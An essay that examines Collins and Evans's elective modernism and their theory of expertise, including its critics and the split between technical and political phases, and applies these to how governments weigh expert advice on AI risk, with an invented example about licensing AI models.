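# Elective modernism and bodies that report expert consensus on AI

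## Background: who counts as an expert and what governments ask of experts

Elective modernism is the view that a democratic society should choose to value science for its norms, such as honesty and the effort to find out where one's own claims fail, whether or not science succeeds in a given case. Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists at Cardiff University who hold this view, also propose a new public body, which they call the owls, to tell governments what the relevant experts agree on and how firmly. Their examples come mostly from older disputes over vaccines, radioactive fallout and the physics of gravitational waves. Governments now face a similar difficulty in judging what experts agree on about artificial intelligence.

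General-purpose AI means AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that can perform a wide range of tasks. Several bodies now report to governments on its risks, including the group of more than 100 experts who wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific panel at the United Nations, and government institutes that run their own tests on models.

The case of Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, shows why governments want such help. In September 2026, according to MPR News' *St. Thomas AI ethics expert* (2026), the heads of the top American AI companies called for a global slowdown after two AI researchers warned that the technology could end humanity. On 1 October, PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026) reported that Narayan was looking for a middle ground between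 "doomerism" and "boomerism". Two months later, Lynch's *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction* (2026) reported that Narayan seemed worried about extinction too, and that the prime minister had told MPs of a warning that AI could advance beyond human control.

These statements are compatible, since a person can think a risk is real and still find much of the talk about it overheated. But a minister has to decide how much weight each warning deserves without being able to do the research personally. Von Knebel notes in *Bridging the Expertise Gap* that regulators also struggle to recruit specialists, because private companies pay more. So the minister depends on advisers, and needs some reason to listen to these advisers rather than others.

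### Three waves of science studies

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, Collins and Evans (2002) divided the history of their field into three "waves", each with a different account of why scientists should be listened to. They acknowledged that this history was a caricature.

During the first wave, in the 1950s and 1960s, scholars assumed that science was the best source of knowledge and tried to explain its success. In *Populism and Science*, Collins and Evans (2019) name the philosopher Karl Popper, who looked for the logic of scientific discovery, and the sociologist Robert Merton, who looked for the social conditions in which science thrives. Scientific training entitled people to speak with authority in their own field and often in other people's. Decisions involving science were made from the top down.

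The second wave began in the early 1970s. Thomas Kuhn's 1962 book on scientific revolutions had suggested that more than logic decides which ideas scientists accept, and sociologists went to watch scientists argue. They found that experiments alone did not end the arguments. If a second laboratory repeats an experiment and finds nothing, the failure counts against the original result only if the second laboratory did the work competently. But much experimental skill is tacit, meaning that people learn it by practice and cannot write all of it down, so no checklist can settle a dispute over whether the repeat was done properly. Collins named this the experimenter's regress, and in Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins* (2015) he said that such an argument can go on forever. In practice, these arguments end partly for social reasons.

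If science works that way, it is hard to defend trusting scientists on the grounds that they have special access to the truth. Some analysts went further and treated ordinary people's judgement as equal to scientists'. Collins told Physics Today that these analysts ended up justifying vaccine scares, which seemed crazy to him.

The third wave is Collins and Evans's own attempt, begun in the 2002 paper, to rebuild a case for expertise while keeping the second wave's findings. They concede that scientists have no privileged route to the truth, at least while a dispute is ongoing, but argue that scientists' advice deserves extra weight because of their experience. People who have worked on a problem for years have something to offer that others lack, even if they later turn out to be wrong.

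### Legitimacy and extension

Collins and Evans's 2002 paper addresses two problems. The problem of legitimacy is that the public may refuse to accept the answer when a closed circle of certified experts settles a question that affects everyone. Second-wave scholars responded by showing that people outside the circle also have relevant knowledge, but they set no limit on whose say counts as technical, which is the problem of extension. Collins and Evans admitted that legitimacy was still the more urgent problem in the practical politics of the time, and that extension was mostly an academic one.

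Collins and Evans take their main example from the sociologist Brian Wynne. Fallout from the Chernobyl disaster contaminated the hill pastures of Cumbria, in north-west England. Government scientists had to work out how to manage the sheep, but were reluctant to take advice from the farmers, who knew how sheep and rainwater behave on the fells and had kept flocks near the Sellafield nuclear plant for decades. Collins and Evans regard the farmers as a small group of specialists without certificates, and the dispute as one between two sets of experts. They reject the phrase "lay expertise", though many scholars read the case as proof of it.

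They imagine London financiers buying the farms just before the accident and keeping the farmers on as managers. The financiers would own the sheep and could fairly demand a say in what happened to them, but would still know nothing about sheep. Having a stake in a decision is therefore separate from having expertise about it, and only expertise earns a place in the technical discussion.

The same reasoning can also narrow the group qualified to judge. In July 1984 Britain's electricity board crashed a high-speed train into a flask for spent nuclear fuel, before spectators and television cameras, to show that it could move such fuel safely. The flask survived. Other experts pointed out that the wagon carrying the flask had no wheels, though wheels might have dug into the ground and worsened the impact. They also noted that the track stopped at the point of collision, so no rail could pierce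 the flask. Viewers saw the whole event but had no way of knowing this. Collins and Evans conclude that a narrower group, including experts from the environmental lobby, should have judged the test.

AI researchers have since run into the problem of extension themselves. The 2024 paper *Provocation on Expertise in Social Impact Evaluations of Generative AI (and Beyond)* (hereafter *Provocation on Expertise*) discusses who should evaluate the social effects of generative AI. It adds "experiential experts" to the usual subject specialists, but leaves open how many of each kind are enough and who decides.

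### Kinds of expertise

Collins and Evans treat becoming an expert as joining a group. A newcomer spends enough time among practitioners to absorb their tacit knowledge. How much the newcomer can then do depends on the kind of contact they had.

**Contributory expertise** is the ability to do the work of a specialist field. A hill farmer has it in sheep farming. An engineer who trains large language models has it in training them, but not, for example, in judging whether a model's advice would help someone make a pathogen.

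**Interactional expertise** is fluency in a field's specialist language, gained through long contact with its members, without the ability to do the field's work. *Are experts right or are they members of expert groups?* (Collins, 2018) gives the everyday example of a person who cannot ride a bicycle but has spent so long around people talking about cycling that they can say anything a rider could say.

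Collins tested the idea on himself. He had studied gravitational-wave physicists as a sociologist since 1972. One of them set technical questions for Collins and another physicist in the field, and a panel tried to tell from the answers which of the two was the physicist. Collins did better than the physicist. In a second trial, in which the answers were marked, he scored close to a panel of specialists and clearly above physicists from other fields. Both trials tested the same very persistent man, so they show that such fluency is possible but give little evidence of how common it is. Collins thinks it is common, because managers of large scientific projects rely on it whenever they choose between technical plans that they could not carry out themselves.

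Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford, may be an example from AI. *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (Reich, 2025) describes seven or eight years spent largely in the company of AI people in the engineering buildings. People acquire interactional expertise by spending time this way, and a test like Collins's could show whether a particular person has acquired it.

The concept grew out of an argument about AI. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus held that computers could not be intelligent without bodies. Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher, replied with the case of Madeleine, a woman almost totally disabled from birth who spoke fluently. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, recall that Collins agreed with Lenat about bodies but thought computers could not be intelligent, because nobody could bring them up in a society. In 2016 he still called fluent speech by computers a distant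 dream. Language models have since become fluent without that upbringing. This is a difficulty for the theory, and it makes fluent answers weaker evidence that whoever gives them has spent years among experts.

**Meta-expertise** is the ability to judge experts and their claims. People use it when they judge a politician by whether she seems honest, has been reliable before, and would gain from being believed. Collins and Evans also give the example of cold fusion, the claim that nuclear fusion can happen at room temperature. Martin Fleischmann, who co-founded the field, knew far more about it than any newspaper reader and went on believing in it. But newspaper readers know that mainstream scientists have given it up, and they can use this to decide whom to agree with without judging the physics themselves.

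*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) offers policymakers three questions of this sort: what exactly is the claim, what did the developers test, and do the two match? Its example is GPQA, a respected set of science questions that people often cite as evidence of general reasoning ability. A policymaker can notice the gap between a science test and a claim about general reasoning without being able to answer any of the test's questions.

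Meta-expertise is the kind of expertise a minister can most reasonably be expected to have, but Collins himself calls it unreliable in people without local knowledge. Reading the research papers does not fix this. Collins (2016), in *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, points out that professionals ignore some published papers that look exactly like the others in a journal. An outsider cannot tell which papers these are without help from someone who knows the field from inside.

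### Being an expert and being right

Collins and Evans separate expertise from being right. Most people assume that an expert is someone who is right more often than others, and many philosophers define the word in roughly that way. But experts disagree, so at any moment a good share of them must be wrong. If being wrong disqualified a person, nobody could list the experts until the dispute was over, and by then a government would no longer need the list.

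Politics also moves faster than science. Collins and Evans (2019), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, a book chapter that reuses the title of the 2002 paper, say it can take half a century or more to learn which decision was right. Governments can find out within a year who has the relevant experience. Collins and Evans therefore advise them to aim for the "best" decision, meaning one taken on the advice of the best experts available, and to accept that it may turn out badly. This standard is useful to a minister weighing a warning about extinction, because the minister can meet it before anyone knows whether the warning was true.

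This definition also makes astrologers experts in astrology, because they train for years and share a craft that outsiders cannot easily fake. In 2002 Collins and Evans said little about why a government should consult astronomers instead. They suggested that a relevant field must be continuous with the work of the scientists already involved, as sheep farming is with radiation ecology, and called their own remarks "groping". They later argued that a society should prefer expertise built up under scientific norms, which is the moral argument at the centre of elective modernism.

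Barrotta and Gronda object to this moral defence, and to the idea that a person can be an expert whether or not anyone recognises it. They see expertise as a relation that rests on trust. They have a point about advisers, who cannot do the job if nobody trusts them. But the Cumbrian farmers did know about sheep while the ministry ignored them, and what the ministry got wrong is harder to explain if expertise depends on recognition.

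A reviewer in *American Scientist* argued that the scheme in Collins and Evans's 2007 book makes sense when one specialty is plainly the relevant one, but works less well when many specialties compete. AI risk looks like the second case. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gathered the judgements of 272 experts, who needed at least two years of work on AI risk or at least three substantive publications to take part. This is a test of experience, much as Collins and Evans would want. Yet only 125 of the 272 listed AI pursuing its own goals against human ones among their areas of expertise, and of the 227 whose type of employer is on record, nine worked at a frontier AI company. All of them may be experts, but it is much less clear that they are all experts on the question the minister is asking.

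Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016), in *Expertise revisited II*, regard deciding which fields bear on that question as a technical judgement. They don't trust politicians and the public to make it alone, given their mistakes over the MMR vaccine, or certified scientists, given theirs over the sheep. They would give the task to a group they call the owls, in which specialists from the field work with social scientists who study expertise.

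## Elective modernism: valuing science for its norms

Collins and Evans still needed a reason for governments to consult astronomers rather than astrologers, and they could not argue that astronomers have privileged access to the truth. *We cannot live by scepticism alone* (Collins, 2009) urged social scientists to "elect" to put science back at the core of society. *Why Democracies Need Science* (Collins and Evans, 2017) developed this choice into elective modernism.

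### The argument

The argument, which Collins and Evans gave again in *Populism and Science*, goes roughly as follows:

1. Experts in a live dispute disagree, so a good many of them must be wrong, and governments usually have to decide before anyone can tell which.
2. At the time of decision, therefore, a government cannot justify listening to scientists by saying that their advice is true or that it works.
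3. Scientists differ from other people who make claims about the world in the norms they try to live up to, whatever they end up finding.
4. These norms are better than their opposites, and many of them are also norms of democracy.
5. A democratic society should therefore choose to value science, and on technical questions should give more weight to people who work by its norms.

Barrotta and Gronda (2019), in *Scientific Experts and Citizens' Trust*, give a more drastic version of the opening argument, starting from the idea that nearly all past theories turned out false, so today's probably will too. Collins and Evans's argument only requires that disputes among experts last longer than governments can wait, which is much easier to accept.

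The norms come partly from Merton, who described four of them:

- Universalism: judge a claim without regard to the personal attributes of whoever makes it.
- Disinterestedness: keep self-interest out of claims about what is true.
- Communal ownership (Merton's word was "communism"): share findings, because they belong to the whole community.
- Organised scepticism: expose every claim to criticism, however eminent its author.

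Collins and Evans add several more:

- Observation: look at the thing before giving an opinion on it.
- Corroboration: try to find further evidence for a claim.
- Falsification: try to work out what would show a claim to be wrong.
- Honesty, integrity and clarity in making claims.

Collins and Evans call these norms "formative aspirations", because people count as scientists by aiming at them, even if they often fall short. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *Common Sense Keeps Breaking Through*, quotes their example of phrenology, the doctrine that the shape of the skull reveals a person's character. The historian Steven Shapin found that phrenology's opponents in nineteenth-century Edinburgh won partly through their social and political connections there. Collins and Evans accept this history, but still think that both sides should have tried to keep Edinburgh politics out of the dispute,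 and that nobody would want local politics to decide such a question.

Merton had defended his norms by their results, arguing that science had helped to win the Second World War and flourished best in democracies. Collins and Evans drop this defence, and say that their argument is moral and makes no prediction about growth, jobs or technology. They say it is simply better to try to find out how a claim could be wrong than not to try. In a passage of the 2017 book that Barrotta and Gronda quote, they insist that "better" here "does not mean better at anything, it just means better". Readers who want more justification can imagine a society with the opposite norms, such as the one in George Orwell's *1984*, with its Ministry of Truth. Bushanska's review of the book quotes a blunter passage, in which Collins and Evans tell readers who do not find the alternatives abhorrent that there is "something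 wrong" with them.

Scientific norms are linked to democracy because arbitrary authority and discrimination are bad ways to run a country and, for the same reasons, bad ways to find things out. Scientists who live up to their norms therefore set an example for public debate. Collins and Evans also warn scientists against justifying their budgets on other grounds, such as the entertainment astronomy provides or the profits of biological start-ups.

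Elective modernists value a way of working, and people outside the scientific profession can work that way too. The views of a hill farmer who checks her observations carefully may deserve more weight than those of a professor who will not listen to anyone outside his discipline.

### Science as a check on power

Collins and Evans also value science as one of the institutions that restrain governments. They contrast democracy with populism, by which they mean government that treats the view of its own supporters as the fixed will of the whole people, and those who disagree as traitors. Opposition parties, independent courts, second chambers and a free press all make this harder, and Collins and Evans argue that scientific experts do too. A government finds it harder to do what it wants when independent people say in public what the evidence shows.

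Their example is the size of the crowd at President Trump's inauguration in 2017. The new administration said it was larger than the crowd at President Obama's. Experts agreed that the photographs showed otherwise, and Trump's counsellor Kellyanne Conway called the administration's version an "alternative fact". Collins and Evans see this as an attempt to take authority over such facts away from people who know how to read photographs and give it to politicians who say they know the people's will, and they think it would be a mistake to dismiss it as foolishness.

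Experts are a weaker check on a government than judges, who can stop it from acting. Scientists can only advise, and a government may overrule them as long as it does so openly. Collins and Evans favor this limit because giving experts more power would replace populism with technocracy. Expert advice therefore restrains a government much as a newspaper does, by making some actions embarrassing. This works only if voters care, which may be why a chapter on the third wave in *The Oxford Handbook of Expertise and Democratic Politics* ends with a call for civic education about science and democracy.

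It is less clear that this part of the case is purely moral, as Collins and Evans want it to be. Restraining a government is a practical benefit, and it seems to depend on the experts usually being right. The photographs embarrassed the administration because photographs are good evidence of a crowd's size. If equally honest and independent people had estimated the crowd from tea leaves, their disagreement with the administration should not have embarrassed it.

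Shalizi objects that Collins and Evans do not explain why an undemocratic government could not take advice from owls just as effectively. He adds that democracies can punish inquiry too, as Athens did when it executed Socrates. An autocrat could benefit from good advice given in private, but advisers who cannot speak in public do little to restrain him. The argument about checks on power therefore still gives democracies a reason of their own to protect independent experts.

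### Forecasters who are often wrong

Economic forecasting is a hard case for elective modernism, and Collins and Evans chose it themselves. After Britain left the European Exchange Rate Mechanism, which had tied the pound to other European currencies, the government appointed a panel of independent forecasters, which first met in February 1993. Evans interviewed the panel and other leading forecasters. Times Higher Education reported his finding that different teams produced different forecasts even with the same model, because the forecasters' own judgement determined the result. Evans (1999), in *Economic Models and Policy Advice*, concluded that the models give no objective basis for policy but do help people debate it on an equal footing.

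These forecasters are still experts in Collins's sense despite their poor forecasts, and in the 2017 book he and Evans say that governments should keep using the forecasts. Collins (2014), in *Symmetry, Forced Asymmetry, Direct Apprehension and Elective Modernism*, goes further, writing that elective modernists "love the econometric forecasters who get the economy wrong year-after-year", provided they seek the truth with integrity. He says the same of parapsychologists, who study telepathy and similar claims, and of physicists who think their experiments refute relativity. He even includes the scientists whose belief that antiretroviral drugs are poisonous led President Thabo Mbeki not to distribute the drugs in South Africa.

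Collins does not want all of these people to advise governments. He would keep parapsychology and anti-relativity physics out of political decisions, and he blames Mbeki for not listening to the people who seemed wisest at the time. But then the norms alone cannot determine who should advise. A parapsychologist and an econometrician may both be honest, look hard for their own mistakes and have poor records, yet only the econometrician gets to advise the Treasury. Collins answers that policy should follow the judgement of the wisest people, and he admits that this "begs a load of questions". In practice he seems to mean people in the scientific mainstream.

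Shalizi thinks Collins and Evans overlooked another option. If nobody can forecast the economy reliably, a government could try to design policies that do not need forecasts. Unemployment benefit is an example, since spending on it rises when people lose their jobs, whether or not economists predicted the recession.

This seems right. The norms may help a finance minister decide whom to ask, but to decide how much to rely on the answer, she also needs to know how often the forecasters have been wrong and by how much. Forecasters who take falsification and honesty seriously will keep and publish that record, so following the norms also means attending to reliability. Evans (2014), in *Expert advisers*, defends economic forecasters as useful even when they are wrong, and their usefulness also depends on results.

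### Shalizi's objections

Shalizi likes much of the 2017 book. He thinks owls could be valuable, and he welcomes a defence of science by two sociologists of science. He mainly objects to the reasons they give.

Collins and Evans ask how anyone could prefer the opinion of people who have not looked into a matter to that of people who have. Shalizi replies that a priest could just as well ask how anyone could prefer the opinion of people who ignore the gods to that of pious people who consult the oracles. If a norm can be supported just by pointing out that its opposite sounds bad, a society brought up on oracles can support its norms equally well. Bushanska argues that common sense gives little independent support for science, because Collins and Evans accept that scientists help to shape the society around them, presumably including its common sense.

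Collins and Evans answer that people who prefer prophecy to observation owe everyone an explanation, and that once they have given it, only a choice remains. Their thought experiment about Orwell is more persuasive, since people who disagree about the gods can still agree that they would dread a Ministry of Truth. But a society that consulted oracles need not resemble *1984*. Its priests could be honest and disinterested, share every omen with the public, and give every question the same attention, whoever asked it. They would lack the habit of checking whether the omens came true, and the obvious reason to want that habit is that it catches mistakes.

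Shalizi's second objection is that Collins and Evans do not give reliability as a reason to value observation, although observation is overwhelmingly more reliable than oracles where the two conflict. They refuse to rest their case on this because observers are sometimes wrong too, but Shalizi points out that a method can be better without being perfect. Barrotta and Gronda make the same point about reliability by imagining a world in which the past keeps changing unpredictably. What people saw yesterday would be no evidence of anything today, and it is hard to believe that they would still prize careful observation as a moral value.

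Barrotta and Gronda also accuse Collins and Evans of counting only the occasions when experts failed, such as the 2008 financial crisis. They also see a moral problem in the moral defence, because citizens go to experts to be better informed. If experts cannot inform them, a government that encourages citizens to keep asking is deceiving them.

Collins and Evans can partly answer this, because they offer the moral argument as an additional defence of science and leave room for others to defend science by its truth. Barrotta and Gronda acknowledge this but doubt that Collins and Evans mean it. Collins, however, wrote in a Times Higher Education review of *An Instinct for Truth* that his kind of sociology is compatible with regarding scientific expertise as "the pre-eminent source of knowledge about the natural and the social". If he believes this, he already has a reason to listen to scientists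 that does not depend on their norms.

Shalizi has the better argument about reliability. Even before a dispute is settled, a government can know that people who observe, test and criticise have done better over many earlier disputes than people who consult entrails. Collins and Evans are right that nobody can tell during a dispute which expert will turn out to be correct. They could add this track record to their case without giving up much, because it does not tell anyone which side to believe today.

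Shalizi does suggest one way to rescue something like elective modernism. The anthropologist and philosopher Ernest Gellner thought that people have to accept the scientific outlook more or less as a package, and that no neutral argument could compel them to accept it. But part of the package's appeal is that it works. Accepting it also does not require deferring to every discipline that claims to belong to it, so the problem of the forecasters returns.

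Shalizi's third objection is that Collins's argument also applies to sociology. Collins spent decades arguing that social processes settle scientific disputes. If that makes physicists less believable, it should make sociologists less believable too, including any who serve as owls. Collins and Evans acknowledge the difficulty. They write that scientists must disbelieve the sociologists to do good science, and that sociologists must often ignore their own findings while producing them. They advise learning to "compartmentalise". Shalizi suggests that "doublethink" is a better word, and that an analysis that undermines itself may contain a mistake.

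The best answer to the charge is that the sociology is a method and does not imply that scientists are wrong. Collins told Physics Today that he has seen relativism this way since 1980. His 2014 paper uses the Catholic belief that bread and wine become the body and blood of Christ as an example. A sociologist explains by upbringing why many people in the south of Ireland hold this belief and many in the north reject it, without settling whether it is true. Likewise, a social explanation of why physicists agree does not settle whether they are right. This answers much of the charge, though it fits badly with the passages in which Collins and Evans say that the second wave left science with no special claim to truth.

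Collins also argues that people know their own social world more directly than physicists know the physical world. Although he had never used public transport in Louisiana, he was certain that he could not buy a second ticket on a Baton Rouge bus to keep the next seat empty. He told a physicist that they were both surer of this than the physicist would be of the first gravitational wave. He is probably right about the bus, but it is much harder to know whether a scientific community has reached agreement. Collins needed decades of fieldwork to be able to judge that in one field.

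In a later paper, *STS as Science or Politics*, Collins, Evans and Weinel (2017) make the narrower claim that sociologists of science are experts on consensus, not on what scientists have found. They also observe that their colleagues are horrified when tobacco companies pay scientists to keep a false controversy going, which makes sense only if those colleagues already believe that good science exists. This is a fair point against other sociologists, but it does not show that sociologists can judge consensus well. To show that, they would need to compare their past judgements with what happened afterwards, which is the kind of evidence Shalizi asked for.

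### What this means for a young field

Nobody can check a warning that AI will cause human extinction against a record of similar warnings that came true. Under elective modernism, this does not disqualify the researchers who give the warning. A minister would ask how they work, including whether they say what evidence would change their minds and whether they publish their methods in enough detail for a critic to find the weak points. Researchers with a financial stake in AI companies would find it harder to meet the norm of disinterestedness. The minister should put the same questions to researchers who dismiss the risk, since they have no proven record on it either.

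These questions cover more than the experience that *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* required of its experts, since an experienced person may never have looked for evidence against their own views.

A field can pass this test and still be unsound. Collins and Evans concede that many fringe scientists are experts and mostly follow all the norms. To tell the fringe from the mainstream, they look at how people balance originality against work within a shared framework. At fringe meetings, originality is valued so highly that little connects one talk with the next. A young field could fail this second test simply because its members have not yet had time to agree on a framework.

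The norms are probably more useful for ruling people out. In the Scientific American interview *Scientists Know Better Than You*, Collins criticised creationists for answering questions in ways that close off further research. A researcher who treats every new result as confirming that AI will end in disaster, or that it never could, has the same fault.

Reliability can also become relevant again before the main question has an answer. People who expect a disaster in ten years and people who expect none can often say what they expect to see in the next two years. If both groups write down these shorter-term predictions, others can check them, and the field starts to build the track record it lacks.

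## The technical phase and the political phase of a decision

A minister who values science for its norms still has to know where those norms apply. Nobody expects a member of parliament, for example, to be disinterested about her constituents or to look for evidence against her party's programme just before an election. Collins and Evans therefore distinguish a technical phase and a political phase in any public decision that involves science, and hold people to different norms in each.

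### What separates the phases

*SAGE advice and political decision-making* (Evans, 2021) defines the technical phase as the settings and moments in which participants intend, or ought to intend, to act scientifically, and the political phase as those in which they intend, or ought to intend, to act by democratic principles. In each phase, people may use only the means that their peers would regard as legitimate. Engineers who disagree about a test result can repeat the test or check each other's calculations, but they can't settle on a figure halfway between their answers just to end the disagreement, as party leaders negotiating a budget can.

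*Expertise in Political Contexts* (Caudill, 2020) reports that Collins and Evans wanted to keep the phases distinct so that science would not blur into the "networking, horse-trading and pork-barreling" of open politics. They accept that scientists have an "intrinsic" politics of their own. Politics becomes extrinsic when someone argues for or against a finding because of its consequences. A toxicologist may object to a rival's result because the rival gave the rats an unrealistic dose, but not because the result would close a factory. Collins and Evans treat science free of extrinsic politics as an ideal that, like perfect justice, nobody will ever fully reach.

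### Three misreadings

Evans corrects three common mistakes about the phases.

The technical phase involves values too, because scientists use them whenever they decide that the evidence for a claim is good enough, or that a small careful study deserves more weight than a large sloppy one. Caudill says that Collins and Evans replace the distinction between facts and values with one between scientific values and democratic values. Experts in the technical phase try to keep explicit political preferences out of their judgements, which is a much more modest aim than having no values.

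The technical phase does not have to come first. Evans thinks technical and political work will usually go on in parallel, each responding to the other. For example, a panel may report that it cannot answer a question in the time available, and a minister may then ask a different one. Even sympathetic writers mistakenly put the technical phase first. Caudill describes the political phase as following the advice, and *The politics and policy of the Third Wave* (Collins, Weinel and Evans, 2010) recommends answering technical questions before making the political decision. The final decision does follow the advice it relies on, but choosing what to ask is also political and happens before the advice is given.

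According to Evans, one institution, or even one person, can carry out both the technical and political phases by attending to different priorities at different times. In many regulatory agencies, the same officials commission research, judge the evidence and write the rules. An official might spend the morning deciding whether a drug trial was sound and the afternoon deciding whether hospitals should pay for the drug. She can do both jobs properly as long as she does not let the drug's price affect her judgment of the trial.

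### What each phase may do

Politicians frame the question, and Evans holds them mainly responsible for asking the right one. He blames the British government more than its Covid advisory group for the late lockdown of 2020, partly because ministers asked for the wrong kind of advice. Politicians also make the final decision, in which every citizen has an equal stake.

People in the technical phase answer the technical question and say how certain they are. Anyone with relevant experience can take part, with or without a degree, so the Cumbrian farmers would have had a place in it. Grundmann (2016), in *The Problem of Expertise in Knowledge Societies*, complains that Collins and Evans's 2002 paper leaves unclear whether "participation" means taking part in decisions or in making knowledge. Separating the two phases largely clears this up. A farmer's experience gives her a special role when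 officials are working out how sheep take up radioactive caesium, but no more say than any other citizen when parliament debates compensation.

Grundmann's definition of an expert raises a harder problem, because he thinks experts exist to guide action at a client's request. On this view, an adviser who just reports the evidence has done only part of the job, and ministers often ask their advisers what they would do. A conditional answer seems best. The adviser can name the option the evidence favours if the minister cares most about preventing deaths, and a possibly different one if the minister cares most about keeping schools open. The minister gets usable guidance and still has to choose the aim.

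Each side also has to avoid interfering in the other's work. Advisers should not exaggerate how certain their findings are to influence the decision, and politicians should not demand firm conclusions that the evidence cannot support. Caudill, drawing on the 2017 book, adds that politicians should not misrepresent advice to make a political choice look like a technical necessity.

### The minimal default position

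Under the minimal default position, a government may act against expert advice, but it must say openly that it is doing so. *Populism and Science* says that governments should not "ignore, distort or deny" expert advice. Collins and Evans apply a similar rule when the evidence is weak, as they think it often is in economic policy. A government may gamble on one reading of uncertain evidence, but it should admit that people can legitimately hold another.

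An Australian case that Caudill takes from the work of Darrin Durant shows what the rule forbids. In September 2016 a storm in South Australia blew down transmission towers and blacked out the state. Members of the national government blamed the state's reliance on wind power, although officials had advised them that wind power was not the problem. Under the rule, they could have objected that wind farms cost too much or spoiled the view. They could even have cut support for wind power against all the advice they received, provided they admitted they were going against it, but they could not misreport the cause of the blackout.

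The rule excludes technocracy because experts never make the final decision, however strongly they agree. It excludes populism because winning an election does not entitle a government to misreport what the experts found. A party can campaign on closing nuclear power stations, win, and close them all, but its victory is not evidence that the stations were unsafe.

A government can get round the rule by not asking the experts at all, since it then has no findings to overrule. Caudill mentions that the first Trump administration halted a study of how mountaintop-removal coal mining affects people's health. Collins and colleagues partly address this problem by recommending that governments ask as many technical questions as is reasonable and publicise the answers as widely as possible, but a determined minister could still judge most questions unreasonable.

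The minimal default position also places no requirements on a government that follows its experts. A minister who says "I am only doing what the scientists advise" may have already decided the matter by choosing what to ask them. The rule against presenting political choices as technical necessities has to cover that case.

### A constructed example: licensing AI models

In this section's invented example, a government is considering a law that would require developers to get a licence before releasing any AI model above a certain level of capability. Officials would measure capability by how much the model helps an untrained person make a dangerous pathogen. Whether to pass the law is a political decision, but ministers and their advisers have to deal with several smaller questions before making it.

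| Question | Phase | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Which harms should the licence prevent? | Political | It sets the aim of the law. |
| Do the available tests measure the ability to cause those harms? | Technical | Experts can compare test scores with what people manage to do using the models. |
| Can users remove a model's safeguards after its release? | Technical | People can try it and report the results. |
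| How much danger does a new model add? | Resists sorting | The answer depends on what the model is compared with. |
| Where should the threshold lie? | Resists sorting | It combines an estimate of risk with a choice of how much risk to accept. |
| What would it cost developers to comply? | Technical | Accountants and developers can estimate it. |
| Is it fair if small developers bear most of the cost? | Political | It concerns how to share a burden. |
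| How strong must the evidence of danger be before officials refuse a licence? | Resists sorting | It depends on which mistake would be worse. |

Some of the people best qualified to answer the technical questions may have no formal position. Hobbyists who get round AI models' safeguards may know more about how easily those safeguards fail than a professor who has never tried. The manager of a five-person company may know better than an economist how long the paperwork takes. Both would belong in the technical phase for the same reason as the sheep farmers.

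The answer to the question about added danger depends on what the panel compares the new model with. The model might help a person much more than a search engine and a textbook would, but add almost nothing beyond the best model that anyone can already download for free. Both comparisons could be accurate. Which one to use depends on whether the government wants to limit the total danger from AI or only to stop each new release from making things worse. Ministers should make that choice, after which the rest of the question is technical.

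The choice of threshold can be split in a similar way. Suppose the panel estimates that a low threshold would require licences for 40 models and miss one dangerous model in a hundred, while a high threshold would require licences for five and miss one in ten. Ministers can then decide whether the extra safety is worth requiring 35 more licences. But the panel chose which two thresholds to study, and ministers may never hear about a third. Caudill reports that Collins and Evans also worry about politicians being able to choose only from the options experts give them. Ministers can reduce the problem by asking for more options, which is one reason to run the two phases side by side.

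The question about the strength of evidence is the hardest to divide between the technical and political phases. Caudill points out that observation and theory cannot settle how much evidence of risk should make a government act, because the answer depends on the consequences. The panel could report how confident it is that a model is dangerous and leave ministers to decide how much confidence they need. This moves most of the problem into politics, but some remains with the experts, who have to make many small decisions before they have a figure to report. For example, if a tester almost completes a dangerous step with a model's help, someone has to decide whether to record a success. Philosophers call the general problem inductive risk.

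### Jasanoff's and Wynne's objections

Two scholars of science and government, Sheila Jasanoff of Harvard and Brian Wynne, objected to the 2002 paper. Wynne had carried out the study of Cumbrian sheep farmers that Collins and Evans reinterpreted. Evans cites Jasanoff's *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies* (2003) and Wynne's *Seasick on the Third Wave?* (2003) as examples of the view that the phases bring back the split between facts and values or lend support to technocracy. Collins and Evans replied to their critics in *King Canute meets the Beach Boys* (2003).

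The disagreement goes beyond a misreading, because Jasanoff and Wynne argue that technical work involves political choices throughout, from the framing of the question to the judgements experts make while answering it. If they are right, the three awkward questions in the licensing example are typical.

Jasanoff and Simmet (2017) give a later version of Jasanoff's argument in *No funeral bells*. Before anyone can establish a fact for use in policy, someone has to decide which parts of people's lives are worth investigating. Institutions then produce the fact through procedures that reflect a country's ideas about how to use experts. When officials treat the fact as settled, they also settle which matters citizens may still argue about and which future the country is working towards. Jasanoff calls this joint making of knowledge and political order co-production.

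Wynne gave an example when Antonsen and Nilsen interviewed him for *Strife of Brian* (2013). The European Food Safety Authority advised the European Commission on whether genetically modified crops would cause harm, but the Commission wrote the terms of reference, which limited the questions the authority could ask. The authority compared the crops with ordinary intensive farming, so a modified crop could look no worse than normal even though it might have looked needlessly damaging next to a gentler kind of farming. The authority also treated the European Union as a single environment, although growing conditions in Finland and Greece differ a good deal and Austria has many organic farms that modified crops could contaminate. Wynne thinks the wish for a single European market lay behind this supposedly scientific assumption.

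The Commission later proposed to let member states refuse a crop that the authority had approved, but only on non-scientific grounds. A country could not argue that its soil, climate or farms made the crop more dangerous there. This seems to be the most serious practical objection to separating the phases, because whoever decides which questions count as technical can exclude an inconvenient scientific argument by labelling it "political".

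Wynne (2008), in *Elephants in the rooms where publics encounter "science"?*, also argues that Collins and Evans treat public disputes as disputes about who has the right knowledge, when people are often arguing about what the issue means. If officials call a new technology a "risk issue", they imply that people worry only about risk. Anyone who still objects after hearing the risk assessment looks ignorant. But the objectors may mainly dislike depending on companies or agencies they do not trust. In the licensing example, some citizens might accept every figure the panel produces and still object that a handful of firms will control a technology everyone needs.

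Collins and Evans would treat such concerns as part of the political phase. Wynne anticipates this answer but thinks it separates science from policy too neatly, because he sees the scientific and policy parts of an issue as "mutually established and constituted in practice". Officials then present the mixture to the public as pure science.

### Different norms in mixed practice

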